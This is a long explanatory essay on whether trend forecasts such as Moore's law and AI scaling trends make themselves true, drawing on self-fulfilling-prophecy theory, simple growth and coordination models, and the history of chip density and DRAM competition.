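# Whether trend extrapolations such as Moore's law are self-fulfilling in AI progress

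## What does it mean for a forecast to make itself true?

Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast something has changed and assuming it will keep changing at that pace. Forecasters use it for artificial intelligence (AI) because several important quantities, such as the number of components on a computer chip and the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, have grown by a fairly steady percentage a year for long periods. The people who build the chips and models also read these forecasts, and some of them set budgets by them, so a forecast can affect what it predicts, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. A trend may therefore continue because of something in the technology, or because enough people expected it to continue and paid for it.

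### Exponential growth and extrapolation

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. At 40% a year, 100 becomes 140 after one year, 196 after two and 274 after three, so each year's increase is larger than the last. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate written as a fraction. This gives about 2.1 years at 40% and 3.8 years at 20%. Over ten years, a quantity grows about 6-fold at 20% a year and about 29-fold at 40%.

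On an ordinary graph, exponential growth stays near the bottom axis for a long time and then climbs too steeply to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth on this scale is a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. To extrapolate, the forecaster extends the line and reads off the value at a future date. The method needs no theory of why the line is straight, but it does assume that the growth rate stays the same, and small errors in that rate compound. Someone who assumes 40% growth a year when the true figure is 35% will predict a 29-fold increase over ten years, when the actual increase will be 20-fold.

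Three kinds of such forecasts matter for AI. Moore's law is the observation, first made in 1965 and revised in 1975, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The law of accelerating returns is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's broader claim that information technology keeps improving exponentially as each technology takes over from the last. AI companies also plan around scaling trends. They increase the computation they use for their models by a steady factor each year, and use fitted formulas called scaling laws to predict how far a model's errors will fall as a result.

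People act on trend extrapolations. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes Moore's law as a lasting expectation among engineers, around which industry organised its investment, and treats it as the natural precedent for AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investment decisions.

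### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false idea come true. His example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but like every bank it does not keep enough cash to repay all its depositors on the same day. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails by the end of the next day. Anyone who had believed the rumour could then cite the failure as proof. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

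For a forecast to make itself true, three things have to hold:

1. The forecast changes what people do.
2. What they do changes the outcome, and moves it toward the forecast.
3. Without the forecast, the outcome would have been different.

The last of these does not follow from the other two. A forecast may persuade a company to develop a new machine, and the machine may work, even though a competitor was about to develop the same machine for reasons unrelated to the forecast. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) tests this requirement with a thought experiment in which we replace the belief with a different one, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the outcome changes. If it does not, the belief only reflected what was going to happen anyway. Biggs also widens Merton's definition to cover arbitrary beliefs as well as false ones. The wider definition suits growth forecasts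 better, because it is hard to call a forecast of 40% a year false at the outset if nobody can say what the rate would have been without any forecast.

Biggs's definition is narrower in that it requires at least some participants to misunderstand the process and think that their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to do so, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention. By his standard, chip companies would also be following a convention if they understood that Moore's law held only because all of them worked to meet it. The trend would hold for the same reason whether or not the companies understood it.

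Even the standard example, the bank run, is hard to establish. Biggs reviews the statistical research on American bank runs before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from banks that escaped trouble, which suggests that runs did strike sound banks. But studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his story, found that the banks that failed had already been weaker than those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Currency crises pose the same problem. Paul Krugman, quoted in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), expected that it would generally be "very difficult to distinguish" crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

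Experiments can settle whether a belief makes itself true when researchers are able to plant the belief. In schools, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of those pupils then scored above the median of the others on an IQ test, so the belief had a real but modest effect. Biggs also reports that teachers' ordinary expectations are mostly accurate because they follow pupils' earlier results. A close match between what people expected and what happened is therefore weak evidence that the expectation affected the outcome.

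Researchers cannot run a randomized experiment to test whether Moore's law was self-fulfilling. They can instead look for technologies that improved steadily although nobody was forecasting them, and for technologies that stopped improving while their industry still expected the trend to continue.

### Other reasons for a straight line

A curve that stays straight for decades has at least three possible explanations in which the forecast plays no part.

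A trend may be regular because of the technology itself. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody attributes a view of this kind to the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that Moore's law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. On this view, forecasting the trend has roughly as little effect on it as an astronomer's prediction has on the path of a comet.

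Investment may be steady because it is profitable. If a better chip earns enough to fund the development of the next one, companies will keep developing chips whether or not anyone has extrapolated a trend from past ones. Every company that invests also relies on some estimate of its future sales, but that is an estimate of its own business. To test whether the public forecast affects a company's investment, we can ask whether its budget would change without the forecast.

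The third possibility is that people redefine a quantity when the old version stops growing, or choose, from many quantities, one that happens to have grown steadily. Mody writes that Moore's law has been "continually reformulated to preserve its accuracy". To the extent that this is true, the trend looks steady partly because people changed what it measured.

A forecast is self-fulfilling only if progress depends on the forecast itself, which is a stronger claim than that progress depends on spending. Mody quotes another historian, David Brock, making the weaker claim: "Moore's Law has not and will not happen of its own accord." If the world economy collapsed, chips would stop improving. But that would be true even if profit drove the investment, or if the technology permitted only one pace of improvement, because somebody still has to do the work. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*,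 makes the corresponding point about economics. Every market consists of human action, so a claim that ideas "perform" the market can be correct in a sense too weak to be interesting.

A straight trend line doesn't by itself show which explanation is right. One of Biggs's cases is Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme in Boston. Ponzi promised investors 50% in 45 days from trading in international postal coupons, a trade he never attempted, and paid the early investors with the later investors' money. The sums invested quadrupled every month, which is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. People invested because they believed the scheme paid high returns, and their money paid those returns until the scheme collapsed that summer.

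### Amplification

The more modest form of self-fulfilment is amplification: progress would occur anyway, and belief in it makes it faster. A small model shows how this works. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not describe any actual industry. Let the growth that an industry delivers be

g = b + r·e

Here e is the growth people expect, b is the growth that would occur if nobody responded to any forecast, and r is the strength of the response. The term b includes the regularities of the technology and the investment companies make for profit. If r is 0.5, each extra percentage point of expected growth prompts enough investment to add half a point of actual growth.

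Expectations are correct when e equals g. Substituting g for e gives g = b + r·g, and so

g = b / (1 − r)

If b is 20% a year and r is 0.5, a forecast of 40% annual growth proves correct. The industry then doubles its output measure every 2.1 years, compared with every 3.8 years without the forecast. Belief in the forecast accounts for 20 of the 40 percentage points of growth.

Expectations affect growth in this model, but only a forecast of 40% comes true. If people expect 30%, growth is 20 + 15 = 35%. If they expect 60%, it is 50%. These errors lead people back to 40%. Those who expected 30% and saw 35% will expect 35% next time and see 37.5%, with the gap halving every round. The model behaves this way only while r is positive and below 1. If b is zero, there is nothing to amplify, and growth settles at zero.

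*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) presents a related model, in which the true probability of an event moves part of the way toward an expert's forecast of it. Because the shift is only partial, the only forecast that turns out exactly right is the original probability. In the growth model, by contrast, belief adds to what would have happened anyway, so the correct forecast lies above b.

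An observer who sees people expect 40% and get 40% therefore learns almost nothing about r. For example, the three industries below have identical histories as long as expectations are correct.

| Growth without any response (b) | Strength of response (r) | Result if people expect 40% | Result if people expect 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 35% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 40% | 32.5% |

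In the top row the forecast has no effect, and in the bottom row it accounts for three quarters of the growth. The rows lead to different outcomes only when expectations are wrong, so the long agreement between Moore's law and the chips that companies produced is compatible with every row. We learn more from times when confidence in a trend rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the technology.

### Strong self-fulfilment

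In the amplification model, only one rate of growth would occur if people expected it. Under strong self-fulfilment, several rates could each occur if expected, and people's expectations determine which one does.

The usual way to show this is a coordination game, a situation in which the best choice for each participant depends on what the others choose. Suppose that a new generation of chips needs a new machine from one supplier and a new chemical from another, and that each product is useless without the other. Each supplier has to commit its money before it knows what the other has done. The payoffs for either supplier, again invented, are these:

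| | The other supplier invests | The other supplier does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | gain of 50 | loss of 30 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

If each supplier expects the other to do the same as it does, both may invest or both may hold back, and neither regrets its choice. Suppose chips improve by 40% a year if both invest and by 10% if both hold back. A trusted forecast of either 40% or 10% would then come true, but a forecast of 25% would fail in both cases. The suppliers' beliefs about each other determine which of the two stable outcomes occurs, since the technology and the payoffs allow both. A public forecast is one of the things that can fix those beliefs, and it doesn't have to convince the suppliers fully. A supplier that thinks the other will invest with probability p expects to gain 50p − 30(1 − p) from investing, which is positive once p exceeds 37.5%.

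A loss of confidence has different effects under amplification and strong self-fulfilment. With amplification, growth slows as confidence falls, but an industry that expects no growth still grows at 20%. With strong self-fulfilment, as in the coordination game, confidence can fall for some time without affecting growth. Once it falls below the threshold, both suppliers stop and growth drops at once from 40% to 10%.

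*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) studies large groups of people in the suppliers' position, called "trackers", who act as they expect others to act. When nearly everyone is a tracker and everyone believes the forecaster, a published forecast can come true even where no forecast kept secret could have been correct. In such a group, the forecaster is limited by credibility.

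Chip-making has some features of the game. Mody explains that chips are made in many steps by different firms, that a change in one step requires changes in others, and that the firms must plan all this long before the chips exist. He says even chief executives are largely locked into Moore's law because they believe their collaborators and competitors are. Brock compares the industry's leading institutions to a parliament, saying they "legislated" the law because they needed a common target. Strong self-fulfilment requires this structure, but the structure leaves open how large the gap between the two outcomes was, and whether ordinary contracts between suppliers would have closed it without Moore's law as a target.

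### Can a published forecast be correct?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that forecasting human affairs was impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that any economic forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome, and so would invalidate itself.

Two articles from 1954 addressed how a forecast can affect its own outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered prices, and a separate article by Herbert Simon considered election forecasts that shift voters toward the leading or the trailing candidate. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one. They asked whether a public prediction can still come true after people have reacted to it.

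R(e) is the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes the figure e. A public forecast is correct if R(e) = e, and such a value of e is called a fixed point. A fixed point exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. In the growth model, publishing 0% leads to growth of 20%, above the forecast, while publishing 100% leads to growth of 70%, below it. Because R is continuous, the outcome can't go from above the forecast to below it without equaling it somewhere in between, which in this model happens at 40%.

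This proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan 1980) extended the analysis to markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions other critics who doubt that human reactions are continuous enough for the theorem to apply very often.

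Their doubt applies when people respond to thresholds. Suppose that a technology is growing at 40% a year, and that a government will restrict it, cutting growth to 10%, if the official forecast reaches 30%. Publishing any forecast of 30% or more triggers the restriction, so growth falls to 10%. Publishing any lower forecast leaves growth at 40%. No published forecast can be correct, although a forecast of 40% would be if it were kept secret.

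A self-defeating forecast causes reactions that make it false. Merton mentioned the type in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the everyday example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill. In the growth model, self-defeat corresponds to a negative r. Companies that expect rivals to pay for basic research may cut their own spending on it, and if they all reason this way, the research does not happen. With b at 20% and r at −0.5, an expectation of 20% growth produces growth of 10%, and the only forecast that would still be correct after people react to it is about 13%.

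### Theories that change what they describe

The most detailed study of a forecast-like idea at work in an industry is MacKenzie's (2006) book on finance, *An Engine, Not a Camera*, which argues that economic theories of markets changed the markets they described. He calls this performativity and separates several levels of it. Traders and regulators may simply use a theory, or their use of it may make a practical difference. A theory makes itself true only at the strongest level, which he names "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, where its use makes the market more like the theory.

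His main case is the pricing of options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell something at a set price up to a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a formula for what an option should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago that year. Black sold traders sheets of prices calculated from the formula. Traders used the formula to find pairs of options on the same share where one was too cheap relative to the other, then bought that one and sold the other. These trades pushed market prices toward the formula's prices. Economists later tested the formula by looking for the same discrepancies that traders had been removing, and found a good fit. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the exchange, concludes that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its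 assumptions more accurate and because traders used it, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

MacKenzie argues that if Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave half or double the right price, general adoption would not have made it true. Either the buyers or the sellers would have lost money steadily, and others would have profited by trading against them. Healy adds that the formula spread partly because it was a real discovery about how to price options, so adoption alone cannot explain its success. The same limit should hold for growth forecasts. If Gordon Moore had predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every month, the chip companies that spent money to keep up would have gone bankrupt, however many of them believed him. A forecast can influence which of the growth rates that the technology and the market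 will support actually occurs, or raise the rate within that range.

Mody applies MacKenzie's phrase to Moore's law, calling it a very durable engine. But *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes cases in which using a model undermines the model's own assumptions, which is worse than the model merely fitting badly. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, connects the idea with the stock market crash of October 1987. Option theory assumes that an investor can buy and sell without moving the price. Large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a technique derived from option theory, to limit their losses by selling as prices fell. The assumption was reasonable for one investor. But when many followed the same rule on the same day, their sales may have helped push prices down further, which would have required them to sell more.

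## What did Moore's law predict, and how well did it hold?

Gordon Moore made the forecast now called Moore's law in 1965, when he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. Most engineers still wired separate transistors, resistors and capacitors together on a board. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts these components on a single piece of silicon, but chips cost much more at the time. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that NASA and the US military were the only real customers for chips. Moore wanted to show that chips would become the cheapest way to buy components.

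### The 1965 forecast

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, began with the cost per component. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold ten components or twenty, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and the manufacturer has to recover the cost of ruined chips from the working ones. As the number of components grows, the cost per component therefore falls to a minimum and then rises.

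A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Moore's own, gives a curve of this shape. Suppose that a chip costs C to make, holds n components, and works with probability e^(−n/k), where k is larger in a factory that leaves fewer flaws. Then

cost per component = C · e^(n/k) / n

The cost per component is lowest when n equals k. If C is $10 and k is 50, a component costs $1.22 on a chip of 10 components, 54 cents on a chip of 50, and 74 cents on a chip of 100. If cleaner manufacturing raises k to 100, the lowest cost per component falls to 27 cents, on a chip of 100 components. Better manufacturing thus lowers the minimum cost per component and raises the number of components per chip needed to reach it.

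In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. His graph of the trend had five data points, starting with a single Fairchild transistor from 1959 and ending with a chip of about 64 components that the company had not yet released. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line representing a doubling every year. Moore forecast 65,000 components for 1975, close to the 65,536 that result from doubling one transistor every year from 1959.

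Moore also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. Existing techniques could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so the chip would need about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, were already an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip work. He called the long-term growth rate "a bit more uncertain" than the short-term one, and later said in *Gordon E. Moore*, a Scientific American interview, that precision had not mattered to his argument.

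The forecast was nonetheless very accurate. By 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, according to Mack. Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* likewise counts nine doublings in ten years, compared with the ten that Moore had forecast. The number of components therefore grew by about 87% a year, rather than the forecast 100%. However, Intel was not yet selling the memory chip and later abandoned that type of chip. Moore had also forecast the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, whereas this chip was one of the most complex that anyone could make.

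### The 1975 revision

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. He split it into three factors, which multiply together:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and narrower gaps between them | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer design of circuits and components | about 100 | 6.7 |
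| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Better design had contributed the most, by giving up less of the chip to wiring and to the barriers between components. Moore thought this source of progress was nearly exhausted. Intel's new memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which passes electric charge from one cell to the next and needs no contacts inside the array. Because the chip wasted almost no area, he thought better design could add at most another factor of four.

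Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the old pace. He therefore forecast that the number of components would be doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. These two factors had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years, so his forecast was slightly cautious.

CCD memory then failed commercially because background radiation caused errors in it. The slowdown came almost at once instead of around 1980, and chips held fewer components than Moore's new curve predicted. But Moore was right about the rate. Mack reports in IEEE Spectrum that microprocessors have doubled their transistor counts about every two years since the early 1970s, and that memory chips doubled theirs about every 18 months.

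### Several laws under one name

Moore's 1975 graph has four points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but none from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Companies could have built larger chips but had not yet designed products that needed them. Moore was plotting the limit, so he had a reason to leave out the smaller chips. But in 1977 Intel's other founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in *Science* under a title that no longer restricted it to "complex" circuits. Readers could then take it for an unbroken record of the chips on sale, although chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line.

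The quantity the law described also changed. In 1965 it was the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, and in 1975 it was the number on the most complex chips. By the early 1980s, people mostly applied the law to DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, whose identical cells are easy to pack closely. Microprocessors hold fewer transistors per unit of area, so writers often tracked their speed instead, in millions of instructions per second. Mack describes another shift, from putting more transistors on each chip to making each transistor smaller and cheaper. By then, most chips did not need as many transistors as a factory could fit on them.

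The best-known version, in which computing power doubles every 18 months, has no clear origin. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Scientific American. In an interview with Engineer Live he guessed that the figure came from Dave House, who had worked at Intel. The choice of version makes a large difference within ten years:

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
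| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| Popular version | Computing power | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months | 32-fold |
| DRAM chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | Transistors per square millimetre | 26 months | 25-fold |

The last row comes from a fit to 43 DRAM chips of five successive generations. Their density grew by about 31% a year, doubling every 26 months. (These figures agree only if 31% is a continuously compounded rate, since doubling every 26 months means growing by about 38% each year.) The fitted curve accounts for 76% of the variation among the chips, so individual chips often lay well off the curve. A similar fit to microprocessor speed gives growth of 30% a year and accounts for 97% of the variation. Mack's doubling time for memory is shorter, at 18 months, but it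 is compatible with the DRAM figures because he counts transistors per chip, and chips also grew larger.

DRAM density thus held to a fairly steady pace for almost two decades, much longer than the annual doubling of 1965 had lasted. Meanwhile, people applied the name "Moore's law" to more and more trends. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore observed that it now referred to "almost anything" in the industry that formed a straight line on a logarithmic graph. He hesitated to review its origins because doing so might restrict the definition. He later added in *Understanding Moore's Law* that people had connected it with nearly any exponential change in technology.

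### Where the law stands now

For decades chips became denser, cheaper per transistor and faster at the same time. Density now grows slowly and cost per transistor has stopped falling or is rising, while AI chip performance has grown faster than Moore's two-year doubling.

**Transistor density.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in making advanced chips, started volume production with its N3E process in late 2023, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Its next full generation, N2, followed in late 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* lists an improved version of N2, with the same design rules, as 1.2 times as dense as N3E in logic circuits and 1.15 times as dense for a chip as a whole. At 15% every two years, chip density takes about ten years to double. The generation after N2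 is due in 2028 and should add a little over 20% to logic density, which is no faster than the previous rate.

Longer-range plans are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the projections of imec, a research organisation that works with the main chip makers. Imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stop shrinking around 2030 and stay at 42 nanometres until the middle of that decade. Further gains would come from shorter circuit blocks and from stacking transistors on top of each other. On imec's figures, the basic unit of area for these blocks, their height times the gate spacing, falls from about 6,300 square nanometres today to 1,950 in 2038. Density would therefore triple in roughly 13 years, doubling every seven to eight. Tom's Hardware nevertheless takes the shrinking blocks as proof that Moore's law is still here.

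Transistors used to get cheaper because manufacturers made them smaller while keeping the cost of each square centimetre of silicon about constant. According to Mack, that cost stayed constant because the share of working chips rose from about 20% in the 1970s to 80–90%, wafers grew, and printing machines became 100 times as fast as well as 100 times as expensive. By 2015, the cost of a given area was rising by about 10% a year. Transistors still got about 18% cheaper each year because the area of each one was shrinking by about 25% a year, but Mack expected them to stop getting cheaper soon.

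Analysts disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Milind Shah of Google, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, found that it has been flat since the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that one version of the 3-nanometre process still cut the cost by about 15%, the smallest reduction for any major process in more than 50 years.

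The newest estimates show the cost per transistor rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models the manufacturing cost of a large AI chip and finds that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 on A16, planned for 2026. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures. Hutcheson (2025), who championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, declares it dead in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* because the cost of a given area of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Moore argued in 1965 that companies would build denser chips because each component would become cheaper. In that sense, the law no longer holds for large AI chips. According to Bajarin, AI companies buy them anyway because the computing is worth the higher price, and without that demand, progress in manufacturing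 would probably have slowed much more.

**Performance of AI chips.** Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia makes most of those. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia models released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, grew by 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years. In the more precise 32-bit format, it doubled every 1.67 years. Prices also rose, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year, doubling every two years. The rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its memory doubled only every 3.4 years, and slow data transfer can keep the chip from reaching its peak speed.

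Much of the gain came from specialisation. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, in 2017, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Its chips also grew to nearly the largest size that printing machines can make, and in 2024 Nvidia began joining several pieces of silicon into one processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at these rates, because several of the improvements are short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

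The measured rate also depends heavily on what is counted. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, refers to a claimed 1,000-fold gain in the company's chips between 2016 and 2024, or a doubling every 0.8 years. But that figure compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so this change accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes from a shortcut that works only when half of the numbers are zero. Without these, the gain is about 125-fold, or roughly 83% a year. The research group Epoch AI found growth of only 36% a year in 16-bit speed, because it included many other devices and analysed the specialised units separately. A doubling every two years is 41% a year, which is slower than the adjusted Nvidia figure but faster than Epoch AI's.

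### What a changing definition does to accuracy

Moore's 1965 forecast could be proved wrong because it specified what would grow, how fast and for how long. Continued annual doubling would have meant 67 million components per chip by 1985, but in 1975 Moore forecast several million instead. The revised version kept the name and reputation of Moore's law, although at the original rate the law would count as an extrapolation that worked for ten years and then failed.

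The revision was still a proper forecast, because Moore published the new rate before the slowdown was visible and explained his reasoning so that others could check it. He did, however, know about chips in development at Intel that outsiders had not seen. He also named a condition for failure. Hutcheson recalls in *Moore's Law broken?* that in the 1990s Moore expected the law to fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%.

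Some recent versions have no such condition, and it is hard to think of any chip that would prove them wrong. Hutcheson declares the old law dead and proposes a new one in which denser chips and better materials "drive up value", but he gives no rate or date. *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022), from ASML, which sells the machines that print chips, predicts that the law will continue even as the developments behind it change.

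Choosing afterwards which quantity a law was about makes the law look accurate, even when each choice is honest. If an industry tracks five quantities, and each has an independent 30% chance of keeping its old growth rate for another decade, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Someone who picks the quantity at the end can therefore be right 83% of the time, even though each forecast fails 70% of the time.

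The 26-month pace of DRAM became "Moore's law" only after manufacturers were already keeping to it. Revisions like this make the close match between Moore's law and actual chips even weaker evidence of self-fulfilment than it would be for a fixed forecast.

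## Did the chip industry make Moore's law come true?

Gordon Moore came to think that the chip industry had made his law come true. In 1996 he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip maker knew that it would fall behind if it didn't stay on the curve. Kevin Kelly quotes this remark in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, along with a 2005 television interview in which Moore again called the law self-fulfilling.

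Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer whom Moore credited with naming the law, gave belief an even larger role. In *Q&A*, an interview with Courtland, he said that engineers will not make the effort unless they expect it to succeed, so their belief "is what causes the thing to happen". Courtland objected that it also had to be physically possible. Mead agreed, and said this was why he had worked out the physical limits. In the late 1960s he and his student Bruce Hoeneisen calculated that transistors would still work at 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the size anyone had thought possible. Mead toured companies, universities and the military to persuade them, and asked Moore for the latest version of his graph before each trip.

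Mead was describing a belief that smaller transistors were possible, and any research project needs to believe its goal is possible. But an engineer who thinks that transistors can shrink a hundredfold might expect it to take 20 years or 60, and Moore's law specifies the rate. For the law to be self-fulfilling, belief in that rate must have changed what people did, and those changes must have moved progress toward the rate. Moore and Mead could see the belief changing what people did, but they couldn't compare the resulting progress with that of a chip industry that had never heard of the law.

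### Before 1975: a tool for Moore's own companies

If Moore's law influenced the chip industry early on, it most likely did so inside the companies that Moore helped to run. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool, which he used at Fairchild and then at Intel to drive the development of new processes and products, sell chips and outcompete other firms. A growth curve is useful to a manager because it sets a standard for future products. If the best chips are expected to hold four times as many components in two years, a proposal for a chip with twice as many is too modest.

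Expectations of progress influenced at least one large decision before Moore published his prediction. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* reports that in the early 1960s Robert Noyce, then at Fairchild, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make because he expected costs to fall quickly. Low prices attract buyers, and higher volumes help a manufacturer cut its costs, so a bet like this can help cause the fall in costs it relies on. Tuomi writes that the whole industry later accepted this way of pricing. However, Noyce was acting on his own estimate of Fairchild's costs. His bet required costs to fall below the promised price, but it did not require the number of components on a chip to double every year.

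There is little sign that other companies used the law in this period. In 2005, Moore said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." But he was recalling events from 30 years earlier, and he often made light of his forecasts. His remark also seems to conflict with Lécuyer's history, although both can be right if Moore used the law to guide Intel while his competitors ignored it.

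By then, the number of components on the most complex chips had grown at close to the predicted rate for a decade. This is evidence against self-fulfilment, because a forecast that hardly anyone used could not have driven the whole industry. The evidence is not decisive, since Moore's own companies made some of the products that defined the trend, including the first and last on his 1975 graph.

The years just after the forecast are harder to explain by belief in it. Chips fell short of the forecast from 1965 to 1968, partly because too few products needed so many components and partly because chip packages had too few connecting wires. As Tuomi recounts, Moore admitted in 1979 that the industry never solved these problems but got around them with two new products. An electronic calculator needed only about four chips, so connecting them was easy. Memory chips were simple to design, and the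 same chip suited many customers. Both products sold in large enough numbers to repay the cost of designing them, and the trend recovered when these new markets appeared.

### 1975 to 1990: the race in memory chips

From the late 1970s, competition in DRAM memory chips set much of the industry's pace. Manufacturers released a new generation every two to three years, and each stored four times as much as the last. A manufacturer's costs fell quickly as it produced more of a chip, so the first company to sell a new generation could build up volume while prices were still high. A latecomer started with high costs and had to match prices that had already fallen.

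Three American companies were the first to introduce the 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, in 1976. In the same year, Japan's trade ministry began a joint research programme with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi. The government paid about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. In 1974, the president of Japan's national telephone company had judged that the country was three years behind the United States in the most advanced chips.

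For the next generation, the 64K chip, most of the American companies tried to introduce designs and processes that they would need for the 256K chip that followed. They ran into unexpected problems and were late. The Japanese companies improved their 16K designs instead, and reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. Of the American companies, only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept pace, by redesigning their chips quickly and at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three quarters of the world market for DRAM.

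Japanese competition kept the 64K chip on schedule. If only American manufacturers had been in the market, their delays would probably have postponed the whole generation, because the few firms that were ready could not have supplied enough chips. Japanese competition also made a shared delay less likely in future, since companies in different countries tended to choose different technical approaches and were unlikely to all get stuck on the same problem.

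Moore believed that his curve had helped the Japanese companies compete. In the 1997 interview with Scientific American, he called it "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry". The industry had previously seemed to move in random directions, he said, which did not suit companies that planned from the top down. Once they saw that each memory chip held four times as much as the one before, they knew what to build next. If Moore was right, the trend changed what these companies did, and their actions kept the trend going.

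It is much less clear that they needed Moore's law for this. A company that saw 4K chips give way to 16K chips could work out that 64K came next. That is still an extrapolation, but any competitor could make it from the products on sale. Most American companies knew the trend too and still missed the date. The Japanese companies did better because they chose a more cautious design, and their government had helped them catch up.

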